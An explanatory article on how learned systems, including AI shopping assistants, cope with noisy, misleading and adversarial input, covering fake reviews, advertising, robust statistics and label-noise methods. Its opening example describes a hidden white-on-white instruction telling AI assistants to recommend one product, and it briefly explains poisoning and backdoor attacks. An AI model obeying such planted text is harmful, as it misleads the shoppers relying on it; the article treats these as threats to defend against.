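# Robustness to noisy, misleading and adversarial input in learned systems, including the detection of advertising

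## Noise, misleading content and deliberate attack

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep producing correct and stable output when its input is faulty, unfamiliar or hostile. A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, fraud detectors and the large language models behind chatbots and shopping assistants are all learned systems. They process a lot of material that nobody has checked. Some of it contains mistakes, some is out of date, and some comes from people who profit when the system gets things wrong.

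*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025), a survey of the field, defines robustness formally. A model that computes an output f(x) from an input x is robust to the degree that f(x) stays stable or correct when something disturbs x by an amount δ, or when x comes from a different distribution than the training data did (a distribution shift). This general definition covers disturbances from any source, though the source matters a great deal to anyone building a defence.

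### Five pages about air fryers

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to choose an air fryer, and the assistant opens five web pages. On the first, a shop clerk has mistyped the price of a £93 fryer as £39. The second has an honest three-year-old review that complains about a basket coating the manufacturer has since replaced. The third is a paid listing. The fourth has a glowing review by someone whom the seller paid and who never owned the fryer. On the fifth, someone has hidden an instruction to AI assistants, in white text on a white background, to recommend one model and ignore the rest.

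The typo is noise: error in the input that does not depend on what would mislead the system. The clerk's finger could as easily have slipped on a rival's price, or made the fryer look dearer. The old review is misleading input, meaning input that points to a wrong conclusion whether or not anyone intended it. The fake review and the hidden line are adversarial input, which someone chose in order to make the system err or to serve that person's own ends. (When a language model obeys text that reached it as data, as it might obey the hidden line, researchers speak of prompt injection.)

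The terms overlap because "misleading" describes an input's effect, while "noise" and "adversarial" describe its origin. A typo, for example, can be both noise and misleading. A paid listing is harder to classify because the seller placed it to serve their own interests, but every word of it may be true.

Fake reviews have the best statistics of the five. The Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023), which the UK government commissioned from the consultancy Alma Economics, defines a fake review as one that does not reflect a genuine experience of the product and is meant to mislead consumers. Regulators are still dealing with them. *Fake and misleading reviews*, an announcement by the CMA, Britain's competition authority, names five companies newly under investigation, including Just Eat and Autotrader.

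### Why deliberate errors do not cancel

Accidental errors tend to cancel, so collecting more data reduces their effect. If buyers' ratings of a fryer scatter independently around its true average with a standard deviation of one star, the average of n ratings typically misses the true average by about 1/√n stars. That is a tenth of a star for 100 ratings and a hundredth for 10,000.

If a seller controls a share ε of the ratings (the contamination rate) and makes them all five stars, an honest average of 3.5 becomes (1 − ε) × 3.5 + ε × 5, which is too high by 1.5ε. At a contamination rate of 11%, the error is about 0.17 stars. The formula does not depend on the number of ratings, so at a given contamination rate the error is as large with ten thousand ratings as with a hundred.

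*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured how a small change in a product's rating affects what AI shopping assistants choose. The assistants saw eight listings at a time in a mock online shop, with the position, price, rating, review count and badges of each varied at random. For a product that a model would otherwise pick 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raised the figure to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. The exact figures will not carry over to current assistants, because newer models have replaced these, and in the same experiments a version update alone switched one model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. The finding that a small change in rating can shift many purchases is more likely to hold.

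An opponent also chooses where the errors go. According to the UK government's *Estimating the Impact and Prevalence of Fake Online Reviews*, the full report of the Alma Economics study, most fake reviews are positive, fake reviews are more common among low-quality products, and a fairly small pool of paid writers produces most of them. Negative fake reviews do not cancel out the positive ones, because a fake five-star review of one fryer and a fake one-star review of its rival both make the first fryer look better by comparison.

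A platform cannot correct for fake praise by subtracting a constant from its ratings, because the mix of fake praise and fake complaints changes. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) examined more than 13 million reviews that appeared on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot ties to a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. In the week after such an event, unverified reviews shifted towards one star and away from five, relative to verified ones, and new models rather than lower prices drove the shift. Lerman and colleagues interpret this as firms using the new models to attack competitors. They concede that Trustpilot's filters may instead remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints, which would skew the surviving reviews towards complaints.

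Random noise doesn't change in response to a filter, but people who write misleading content adapt to it. The Department for Business and Trade summary reports that fake reviews have grown more like genuine ones as their writers try to avoid detection, which makes the text increasingly less useful for identifying them. The writers also have a commercial reason to make their fakes convincing. In the study's shopping experiment, with about 4,800 UK participants, crude fakes made people 5.3% less likely to buy the product, while subtle ones made them 3.1% more likely. A filter's past success is therefore decent evidence that it will handle future typos, but much weaker evidence that it will catch future fakes. The mathematical limits on how much corruption any method can withstand also depend on whether the corruption is random or deliberate.

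### Corrupted training data and corrupted input

Bad data can reach a learned system during training, when its makers fit it to a body of examples, or during use (also called "deployment" or "inference"), when the finished system responds to new inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by stage in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or modifies training data to change what the model learns. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a finished model to produce an adversarial example, which is close to an ordinary input but which the model gets wrong. The agency's examples include a stop sign that a vision system mistakes for a speed-limit sign. Some attacks require both stages, such as a backdoor attack, in which the attacker makes the model learn to react to a certain pattern during training and later shows it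 that pattern.

Accidents can also happen during both training and use. An annotator who marks a genuine review as fake adds label noise, which is a wrong answer attached to a training example. The clerk's mistyped price does harm only when an assistant reads the page. NIST excludes inaccuracy that doesn't involve an adversary from its scope. Kumar and Mishra include both accidents and attacks under robustness but list them as separate dimensions with different causes.

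Whether misleading input arrives during training or during use affects how far the harm spreads and how to repair it. If a seller adds mislabelled reviews to a fake-review detector's training data, the detector may misjudge reviews of that seller's products for every shopper until its developers find the bad examples and retrain it. A fake review on one page misleads only the assistants that read the page, and deleting it fixes the problem. The distinction is less clear for language models, because developers train them on text from the internet, and a page that an assistant reads today may end up in its successor's training data.

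### From evidence to a decision

To deal with the fake review, an engineer would probably start with a classifier, a learned program that sorts inputs into classes, here "fake" and "genuine". The UK government report describes the usual procedure. Analysts gather reviews they know to be fake or genuine and set some aside. A training algorithm finds features of the remaining reviews that help predict the label, such as a review's length or the number of days between one review and the next, and gives more weight to the better predictors. The analysts then test the classifier on the reviews they set aside.

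Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results and a constant to get a score s. It then converts s to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Other methods draw more complicated boundaries between the classes, but they usually produce a score too.

Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the filter hides or discounts a review. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine reviews. Recall is the share of fake reviews that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake. (The UK government report swaps these two definitions.) The false-positive rate is the share of genuine reviews that the filter flags. Accuracy, the share of all reviews that the filter classifies correctly, can be misleading. If one review in ten is fake, a filter that never flags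 anything is 90% accurate.

*SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026) measures the trade-off between false positives and missed detections in a detector of AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers. The detector catches 81.4% of the AI-written reviews when its threshold is set for a 5% false-positive rate, and 54.6% when it is set for 1%.

### The chance that a flagged review is fake

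If a filter flags the glowing air fryer review, the assistant's confidence that it is fake should depend partly on the base rate, which is the share of all reviews that are fake. According to the UK government report, that share is 11.1% for home and kitchen products on Amazon.

This estimate is uncertain because the reviews end in 2018 and the training labels identify products whose sellers bought reviews, not the individual reviews they bought. The model's score of above 99.9% on the test reviews also probably overstates its performance, since it judged reviews by features of the product, and reviews of the same product could appear in both the training and test sets. By comparison, Lerman and colleagues note that Trustpilot reports flagging roughly 6% of submitted unverified reviews as fake.

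Bayes' rule combines a base rate with evidence. The prior is what the assistant holds likely before it sees the flag; with nothing else to go on, it should use the base rate, 0.111. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Borrowing the peer-review detector's rates purely for illustration, a flag has probability 0.814 if the review is fake and 0.05 if it is genuine. The posterior is the updated probability:

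P(fake | flag) = (0.814 × 0.111) / (0.814 × 0.111 + 0.05 × 0.889) ≈ 0.67

Counting heads gives the same answer. Among 1,000 reviews, 111 are fake and the filter flags about 90 of them. It also flags about 44 of the 889 genuine ones. So roughly a third of the flagged reviews come from honest buyers, even though the filter wrongly flags only one genuine review in twenty. Changing the base rate or the threshold changes the answer considerably:

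| Base rate of fakes | Chance that a flagged review is fake, at 5% false positives | The same, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 67% | 87% |
| 6% | 51% | 78% |

The stricter threshold looks better in both rows, but it pays for its precision by missing almost half the fakes.

Detection rates borrowed from peer review probably overstate how well a filter would work on product reviews, which are much shorter. A peer review runs to paragraphs, whereas Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, found that Amazon's home and kitchen reviews average about 30 words. They mixed 25 of those reviews with 25 that OpenAI's o1 model had written under instructions to vary the length and include some typos, and asked 300 people in the UK to tell them apart. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. Language models of the day did no better, but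 they tended to accept reviews as real, while people were too suspicious of praise. People were about as likely to judge a real review fake as they were a fake one, so their verdict leaves the prior of 11.1% essentially unchanged.

In the Alma Economics model, the strongest single predictors came from the network of who had reviewed what, rather than from the wording of reviews. Products whose sellers buy reviews share more reviewers with one another than other products do, because the sellers hire from the same small pool. Finding new reviewers for every product is harder than changing a review's style, which is presumably why shared reviewers have remained a useful clue for longer than wording has.

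### Why an advertisement is not noise

An assistant that deletes a paid listing for an air fryer as if it were a typo would lose information. The listing may correctly state the basket's capacity, the warranty and this week's discount, and the discount may appear nowhere else. Taking the listing at face value is also a mistake, because the seller chose which true things to mention and will mention the capacity rather than a loud fan. A careful reader therefore asks how likely the seller would be to print each sentence if the fryer were a poor one. The seller would be unlikely to print "holds 5.5 litres" in that case, since a buyer can check. "Families love it" deserves no weight because the seller would be just as likely to print it about a poor fryer.

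Which facts a product description includes, and how it words them, can measurably affect an AI buyer's choices even when nobody lies. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the AI buyer, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose on average by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one added 23.6 points. The buying models were somewhat less likely to choose a product openly labelled as advertising, but a rewritten description carries no such label. A "Sponsored" tag cut a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%.

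Economists also argue that an advertisement can inform buyers even when its words do not. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer discovers only through use. Advertisers mostly tell the truth about search qualities because buyers would notice a lie. For experience qualities, buyers learn mainly that the brand advertises. Nelson held that this is useful to know because a firm gains more from attracting a first purchase if the customer is likely to come back. Milgrom and Roberts (1984, published in a journal in 1986), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, formalized the idea in a model where repeat purchases are also crucial, and where a firm can signal quality through its introductory price and through spending on advertisements that contain no direct information.

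Lai and Ng (2023) describe whether real advertising works this way as a still unsettled empirical question. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007) surveys rival accounts, including the view that advertising mainly persuades. Air fryers fit Nelson's argument less well than coffee does, because a household may not buy a second fryer for years. A maker of bad fryers therefore has less to lose from disappointed customers than a maker of bad coffee, unless those customers warn their friends or also buy other products from the brand, such as kettles.

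## Deciding how much corruption a system must withstand

No filter can handle every kind of corruption, so its designers have to choose which kinds it should handle. They write this down as a corruption model, a statement of what can go wrong in the data, who or what decides where it goes wrong, and what share of the data it affects. For air fryer ratings, the model might read: "The seller's hired reviewers may supply up to 10% of a product's ratings. They can give any score, but they cannot remove or change honest ratings." The last clause matters because a seller who can also report honest complaints until the platform deletes them will do more harm with the same number of hired reviewers.

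If there is an opponent, the model should also cover the opponent's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which NIST uses to classify attackers. The NIST taxonomy, as presented by Vassilev, lists four capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the results. A hired reviewer who posts a fake review and watches whether the site removes it has query access, even without having seen the filter's code.

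Theorists have worked out what is possible under several standard models, four of which cover most of the cases here:

| Model | What goes wrong | What decides where |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Some training labels flip | Chance, at the same rate for every example |
| Malicious errors | False examples replace some training examples | Chance picks the examples, an opponent picks the replacements |
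| Huber contamination | Some records come from a different source | Chance picks the records, an opponent picks the source |
| Missing data | Some values are absent | Chance, other known facts, or the missing value itself |

### Random label flips

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proves that learning remains possible when each training label flips independently with probability η, for any η below one half. Learning theorists use η for the share of corrupted examples and ε for the error they are willing to accept. When η is one half, the labels are random and contain no information.

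Their method is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of all cases. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label has flipped. The total rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If noise flips a share η of the labels at random, the correct rule disagrees with that share of them. A rule with error ε disagrees more often, by ε(1 − 2η). For ε = 0.1, the gap is ten percentage points with clean labels but only two with 40% noise, when the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and the bad one with 42%. The sample needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean labels, 10% noise requires about 1.6 times the data, 40% requires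 25 times and 49% requires 2,500 times.

The designers don't need to know the noise rate in advance, because they can estimate it from the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules. Computing time can be a bigger obstacle. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete (in practice, probably infeasible for large problems) even when the rules only check that certain features are all present. For some families of rules, they found a faster method that avoids the full search.

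The guarantee also depends on every label having the same chance of flipping. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample, adapted here to reviews. Suppose all the reviews in a collection are genuine, 10% of them are long, and annotators wrongly mark 60% of the long ones and 48% of the short ones as fake. The overall noise rate is 49.2%, still below half. But the correct rule, "all are genuine", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule "long reviews are fake" disagrees with 47.2%, so more data would make the false rule look more certain.

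A wrong rule can have fewer expected disagreements with the data than the correct rule only if the noise rate exceeds one half for some group of examples. Under Massart noise, which *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) describes as a realistic model between random and adversarial noise, the rate may vary from example to example but stays within a fixed limit below one half, so the correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements.

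### Malicious errors

An opponent who chooses the false examples is much harder to withstand. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) assumed that each training example has a probability η of being given to an opponent, who may replace it with anything. The opponent knows the correct rule and the current state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any family of rules, an algorithm can guarantee an error below ε only if η is less than ε/(1 + ε), however much data and computing power it has. To guarantee an error below 10%, for example, η must be less than about 9.1%.

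In the proof, the opponent makes two different rules produce the same data. Suppose the makers of a fake-review detector collect 110 reviews labelled "genuine", ten of which come from an opponent. Plain reviews are always genuine, but the makers don't know which of two rules holds for the rest:

- If reviews with photos are genuine and reviews with discount codes are fake, the honest examples are 90 plain reviews and 10 with photos. The opponent adds 10 with discount codes.
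- If reviews with discount codes are genuine and reviews with photos are fake, the honest examples are 90 plain reviews and 10 with discount codes. The opponent adds 10 with photos.

Either way, the makers see 90 plain reviews, 10 with photos and 10 with discount codes. A detector that rejects the wrong group misclassifies 10% of genuine reviews. Accepting both groups doesn't help, because the opponent does the same to the examples labelled "fake", and the detector then misclassifies 10% of fake reviews. The opponent controls 10 examples in 110, which is the 9.1% in the theorem. Random flips cannot produce this tie below a noise rate of one half, because they don't depend on which rule is true.

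The limit is close to the rates real platforms face. The UK government report estimated that the rate of fakes for home and kitchen products was 11.1%. If fakes entered a training set with "genuine" labels at that rate, and the examples labelled "fake" were equally corrupt, no one could guarantee an error below 12.5%.

Training on only one kind of example lowers the tolerable rate further. For rules that require some combination of n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li showed that an algorithm that sees only positive examples cannot tolerate a malicious error rate of ε/(n − 1) or more, where ε is the target error. With 11 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is 1%.

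A detector that sometimes guesses at random can do somewhat better. Tossing a coin to choose between the two rules in the example would halve the worst-case expected error. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a strategy for one family of rules that tolerates corruption rates approaching 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 16.7% when the error ε is 10%.

An opponent who sees the whole dataset and picks which examples to corrupt (nasty noise) can do more damage than one who can corrupt only examples picked by chance (malicious noise). *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. When a fraction η of the examples is corrupt, the best error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise and 2η with nasty noise, or about 11% and 20% when η is 10%. Blanc and colleagues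 also proved that if the algorithm must work for any distribution of examples, anything efficiently learnable with malicious noise is also efficiently learnable with the same rate of nasty noise, though with a somewhat larger error. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the tolerable rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming that standard cryptography is secure.

### The mean and the median with 10% contamination

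Many systems estimate a quantity, such as a typical price, instead of learning a rule. The usual model of corruption for these systems is Huber contamination, in which each record comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − η and from a distribution the opponent chooses with probability η.

Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and η is 10%. If the opponent places all the false values 10 standard deviations above the true mean, the average of the data rises by 1. If they are 1,000 standard deviations above it, the average rises by 100. The opponent can raise the average by any amount unless the data has a limited range, as star ratings do.

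The median barely moves. The opponent's best strategy is to put every false value above it. The median m is then the point with half of all the data below it, and all of that half is honest. Writing Φ(m) for the share of honest values below m, this gives

0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, so Φ(m) ≈ 0.556 and m ≈ 0.14.

If the honest values are normally distributed and 10% of the sample consists of false, high values, the median is off by 0.14 standard deviations. Moving the false values further out makes no difference. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives the general formula, Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))), where η is the fraction of false values. The "strong contamination" model in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also lets the opponent delete honest values. Replacing the lowest 10% with high values then shifts the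 median by 0.25 standard deviations.

*When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines the breakdown point as the lowest contamination rate at which an opponent can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. But an estimate can be poor well below its breakdown point. At 40% contamination, the formula gives an error of 0.97 standard deviations for the median.

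No other estimator would beat the median's error of 0.14. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with an argument much like Kearns and Li's. If two normal distributions are close enough, the opponent can add different false values to each so that the resulting mixtures are identical. At 10% contamination, this works for means up to 0.28 apart, so any estimate must miss one of them by at least 0.14. A company with ten million records, a tenth of them supplied by an opponent, therefore can't guarantee a more accurate estimate than it would typically get from 50 clean records, where the sampling error is also about 0.14.

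If the data turns out to be clean and normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more records than the mean to reach the same precision.

### Why many dimensions make it harder

A record in a learned system often holds hundreds of measurements. If the system takes the median of each measurement separately, the opponent can cause a small error in every median. With d independent measurements, these errors can combine to put the estimate 0.14 × √d from the true mean, or 1.4 for 100 measurements.

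Removing distant points doesn't solve the problem either, because in many dimensions genuine points are also far from the mean. With 100 measurements per point, a typical genuine point is about 10 standard deviations away, in a random direction. An opponent can put 10% of the data at that distance, all in one direction. None of the false points is unusually far from the mean, but together they move it by one standard deviation.

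The Tukey median generalizes the median to a point that is central from every direction at once. Its worst error at 10% contamination is about 0.28 for normal data in any number of dimensions above one, but computing it is NP-hard. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024), every method before 2016 either took time that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions or had an error that grew with that number. In 2016, two groups, one including Diakonikolas, Kamath and Kane, published efficient algorithms that largely avoided both problems.

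The algorithms exploit the fact that false points can move the mean a long way only if many of them pull in the same direction, and this stretches the data in that direction. In the example with 100 measurements, the variance along the opponent's chosen direction rises from 1 to about 10. The filtering version works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the data and the direction in which the data varies most.
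2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would show, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, look at the data along that direction only, and find a distance beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would have.
4. Remove those points and start again.

The method also removes some honest points, but Diakonikolas and Kane show how to make sure that it removes more false ones. False points that scatter in random directions may survive, but they do little harm because their effects mostly cancel. The final error is at most a constant times √(d/n) + η√log(1/η), where n is the number of records. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second term comes from the contamination and does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the honest data has bounded variance but isn't close to normal, the second term becomes √η, and no method can improve on that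 by more than a constant factor.

The filter works only if its designers know roughly what honest data looks like. An honest but unusual group, such as restaurant owners buying household fryers in bulk, could stretch the data just as a conspiracy would. The reliability of the result is also hard to judge. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to measuring the uncertainty of estimates from contaminated data than to making the estimates. It describes itself as the first systematic study of that uncertainty in many dimensions when the contamination rate is unknown.

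### When more than half the data is bad

If half the data is false, an opponent can copy the honest data exactly and shift the copy, and then no one can tell from the data which half is real. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) points out that when the honest share α is less than half, there can be 1/α widely separated clusters, any of which might be the true one.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that when only a fraction α of the data is honest, an algorithm can still return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. This is called list-decodable learning. A false cluster has to be about as large as the honest one to be a plausible rival, and there is room for only about 1/α clusters of that size, so the list has about five entries if 20% of the data is honest. False data close to the honest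 data may go undetected, but it can't shift the answer far. For a mean, the best entry is within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where σ bounds the standard deviation of the honest data in any direction.

Choosing from the list requires outside information. Charikar and colleagues estimate that about log(m) trusted records are enough to pick the right answer from m candidates, so even a few carefully checked reviews could be enough to show which of five clusters is honest. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) reports experiments on data from several sources in which a relatively small clean reference set made learning possible even when more than half the data was corrupt. The opponent must be unable to create or alter the trusted records, so a "verified purchase" label is not enough if sellers can buy and review their own fryers.

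### Missing data

Sometimes the data contain nothing false but are incomplete. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, use medical records to explain the standard categories of missing data. Blood pressure readings are missing completely at random if the patients without one are a random subset of all patients. They are missing at random if other recorded facts explain any difference between the missing and recorded readings.

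For example, suppose healthy young patients average 110 and healthy elderly ones 120, and that readings are missing for 80% of the young and 20% of the elderly. With equal numbers in each group, the recorded values average 118, though the true average is 115. Averaging each age group separately and then averaging the two results gives the correct 115.

That correction fails when data is missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among otherwise similar people. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index, which doctors may be more likely to record when a patient is visibly overweight. Product ratings could have the same problem if delighted and furious buyers write more reviews than satisfied ones. Nobody can test for this from the recorded data alone, because the test would need the missing values.

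*Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) adapts Huber's model to data with missing values. If an opponent can insert arbitrary values while honest ones go missing at random, the breakdown point falls from one half to q/(1 + q), where q is the share of honest values that remain visible. For example, if one honest buyer in twenty leaves a rating, an opponent with 4.8% of all accounts can post as many ratings as all the honest buyers together.

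An opponent who can hide values but not alter or invent them is much weaker. For normally distributed data, Ma and colleagues proved that the error falls to zero as the data grows, even if hiding affects most of the records. Hiding can thin out the data by only a limited factor, whereas the ratio between the densities of two candidate normal distributions grows without limit far from the centre, so extreme values can distinguish them. But extreme values are rare, so the part of the error due to hiding shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/√log(n), where n is the number of usable records. Going from a thousand usable records to a million reduces it by about 30%.

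Computing time is again an obstacle when data have many dimensions. In *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) found that reaching an error of ρ in d dimensions takes roughly d × e^(1/ρ²) records if computing time is unlimited, but roughly d^(1/ρ²) for several broad families of efficient algorithms. For 100 dimensions and an error of 0.5, ignoring constants, that is about 5,500 records with unlimited computing time and 100 million with the efficient algorithms. The gap disappears for linear regression, where a simple, fast method comes close to the best possible error.

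### Choosing a corruption model

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. List each kind of input separately, such as star ratings, review text and training labels. Note whether its values could be false, missing or both. (An opponent who makes small changes to a single input needs a different model, which limits the size of the change instead of the share of records.)
2. Ask who would gain from an error in each input, and what they can see, add, change or delete. If nobody gains, start with a random model.
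3. Estimate the contamination rate and round it up. If a check of 300 randomly chosen records finds nothing wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided the checkers can recognize a bad record. People judging product reviews by eye did no better than chance in the experiment by Meng and colleagues. Count independent sources rather than documents, since one seller's text may appear on fifty websites.
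4. Compare the rate with the limits above. If it is too high, collect trusted data, restrict who can contribute, or accept a larger error.
5. Make the assumptions gradually worse until the decision changes. For missing data, *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* calls this a "tipping point" analysis. If one fryer stops being the best choice once 4% of its ratings are fake, and 6% plausibly are, its rating should not settle the matter.

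Several signs suggest that the designers chose the wrong model of corruption. If they assumed random label noise, they can have experts relabel a sample and compare error rates between sellers, languages or lengths of review. Large differences between groups contradict the assumption, and a rate above one half in any group can make a false rule fit the labels better than the true one. If the error rate on trusted test data stops falling as the training set grows, someone may be choosing the errors, although a rule too simple for the task produces the same plateau.

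If a filter keeps finding suspicious points after removing the expected share, then probably either the contamination rate is higher than assumed or honest data doesn't have the expected shape. Checking a sample of the removed records helps to show which. If most of them are genuine, the filter is discarding real customers, probably because the model assumes too much corruption or too narrow a range of honest data.

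## Cleaning the training data

Suppose the makers of a fake-review detector have 50,000 labelled reviews and expect several thousand of the labels to be wrong. They can train on all of the reviews, which works if the errors are random and there is enough data. They can also stop training early, leave out the examples that the model fits worst, or look for the wrong labels and remove or correct them. If they know how often each kind of review is mislabelled, they can adjust the training to allow for it. Researchers developed these methods for accidental errors, and the methods offer much less protection against an opponent who plants training data.

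### Why networks fit the correct labels first

A large neural network can fit random labels, but it fits real patterns sooner. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 networks on the same data for a single pass. The networks consistently got many of the same examples right when the data were real images, whereas examples in random data differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones.

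Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) explain why correct labels have more influence early in training in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. Each example pushes the network's prediction towards its label, with a strength equal to the gap between the two. Suppose there are 100 similar genuine reviews, ten of them wrongly labelled "fake", and the network starts by giving each a 50% chance of being genuine. The 90 correct labels push that figure up with a total strength of 90 × 0.5 = 45, while the ten wrong ones push it down with a strength of 5.

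Once the network gives all the reviews a 90% chance, the two sides balance, at 90 × 0.1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the features that the reviews share can no longer improve the fit. The network can still improve it by using quirks that single out the mislabelled reviews, such as an odd spelling, and then it starts to memorize the errors. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a simple linear classifier with nearly as many features as examples.

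Early stopping ends training before the network memorizes the wrong labels, usually when accuracy on trusted data stops rising. Small-loss selection uses the same effect to find wrong labels. An example's loss is typically −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. At the balance point above, correctly labelled reviews have a loss of about 0.1 and mislabelled ones about 2.3, so the makers can drop the examples with the highest loss. In a variant called co-teaching, two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other to train on.

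Low-loss examples tend to be easy ones. Liu and colleagues note that selecting them slows learning and may leave too narrow a sample. For example, the first genuine complaint about a new fault in an air fryer might look like a labelling error and be left out. Their method keeps every example and adds a term to the loss that pulls predictions towards the network's earlier ones, which reduces the influence of wrong labels.

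These methods work less well on the mistakes human labellers make. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared such mistakes with artificial random ones at the same rate and found that networks memorized the human ones more easily. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, so their mistakes follow patterns that a network can learn.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the makers know how often annotators confuse the classes, they can keep all the data and correct the loss. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, put the error rates in a label-transition matrix, whose entries give the probability that an example of one class carries the label of another. Suppose annotators mark 5% of genuine reviews as fake and 30% of fake reviews as genuine:

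| | Labelled "genuine" | Labelled "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Really genuine | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Really fake | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Now take a type of review that is fake 60% of the time. Annotators will label such a review "fake" with probability

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44.

A network trained on these labels without correction learns to give reviews of this type a 44% probability of being fake. With a threshold of 50%, it will classify all of them as genuine, although most are fake.

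Forward correction converts the network's output before comparing it with the label. If the network gives a probability p that the review is really fake, the probability of a "fake" label is 0.05 + 0.65p. Training fits this label probability to the observed 0.44, which gives p = 0.6. After training, the detector skips the conversion and outputs p.

Backward correction changes the loss instead. If L_f and L_g are the ordinary losses with the labels "fake" and "genuine", a review labelled "fake" now has a loss of (0.95 L_f − 0.30 L_g)/0.65, and one labelled "genuine" has a loss of (0.70 L_g − 0.05 L_f)/0.65. A review that is really fake gets the first loss 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, which averages to L_f, so the annotators' errors cancel on average. The divisor 0.65 is one minus the two error rates. As the rates approach a total of one, the divisor approaches zero, and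 small chance variations in the labels have very large effects. Forward correction doesn't need this division, and it did better in the experiments by Patrini and colleagues.

Experts can estimate the error rates by relabeling a sample. Patrini and colleagues also estimate them without any true labels, by training an ordinary network on the noisy data and finding the review with the highest predicted probability of the label "fake". If that review is unmistakably fake and the network gives it only a 70% chance of the label, annotators must be missing 30% of fakes. This estimate was the weakest part of their method. The correction assumes that annotators make errors at the same rate throughout a class, so a single matrix is wrong if they mislabel long reviews more often than short ones.

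### Finding the wrong labels

Confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, looks for individual errors. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
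2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability that the models gave that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as probably belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave it out of the count.
4. Arrange the counts in a table of given labels against probable classes. The examples for which the two differ are the suspected errors.
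5. Remove the suspects and train a new model, with extra weight on the classes that lost the largest share of their examples.

If the thresholds are 0.9 for "genuine" and 0.7 for "fake", the method flags a review labelled "genuine" as possibly mislabelled when it has a 75% probability of being fake. It does not flag a review labelled "fake" with an 80% probability of being genuine, because the models give "genuine" high probabilities so readily that 80% is weak evidence. Choosing the more likely class would flag both. Like loss correction, the method assumes that error rates depend only on the true class.

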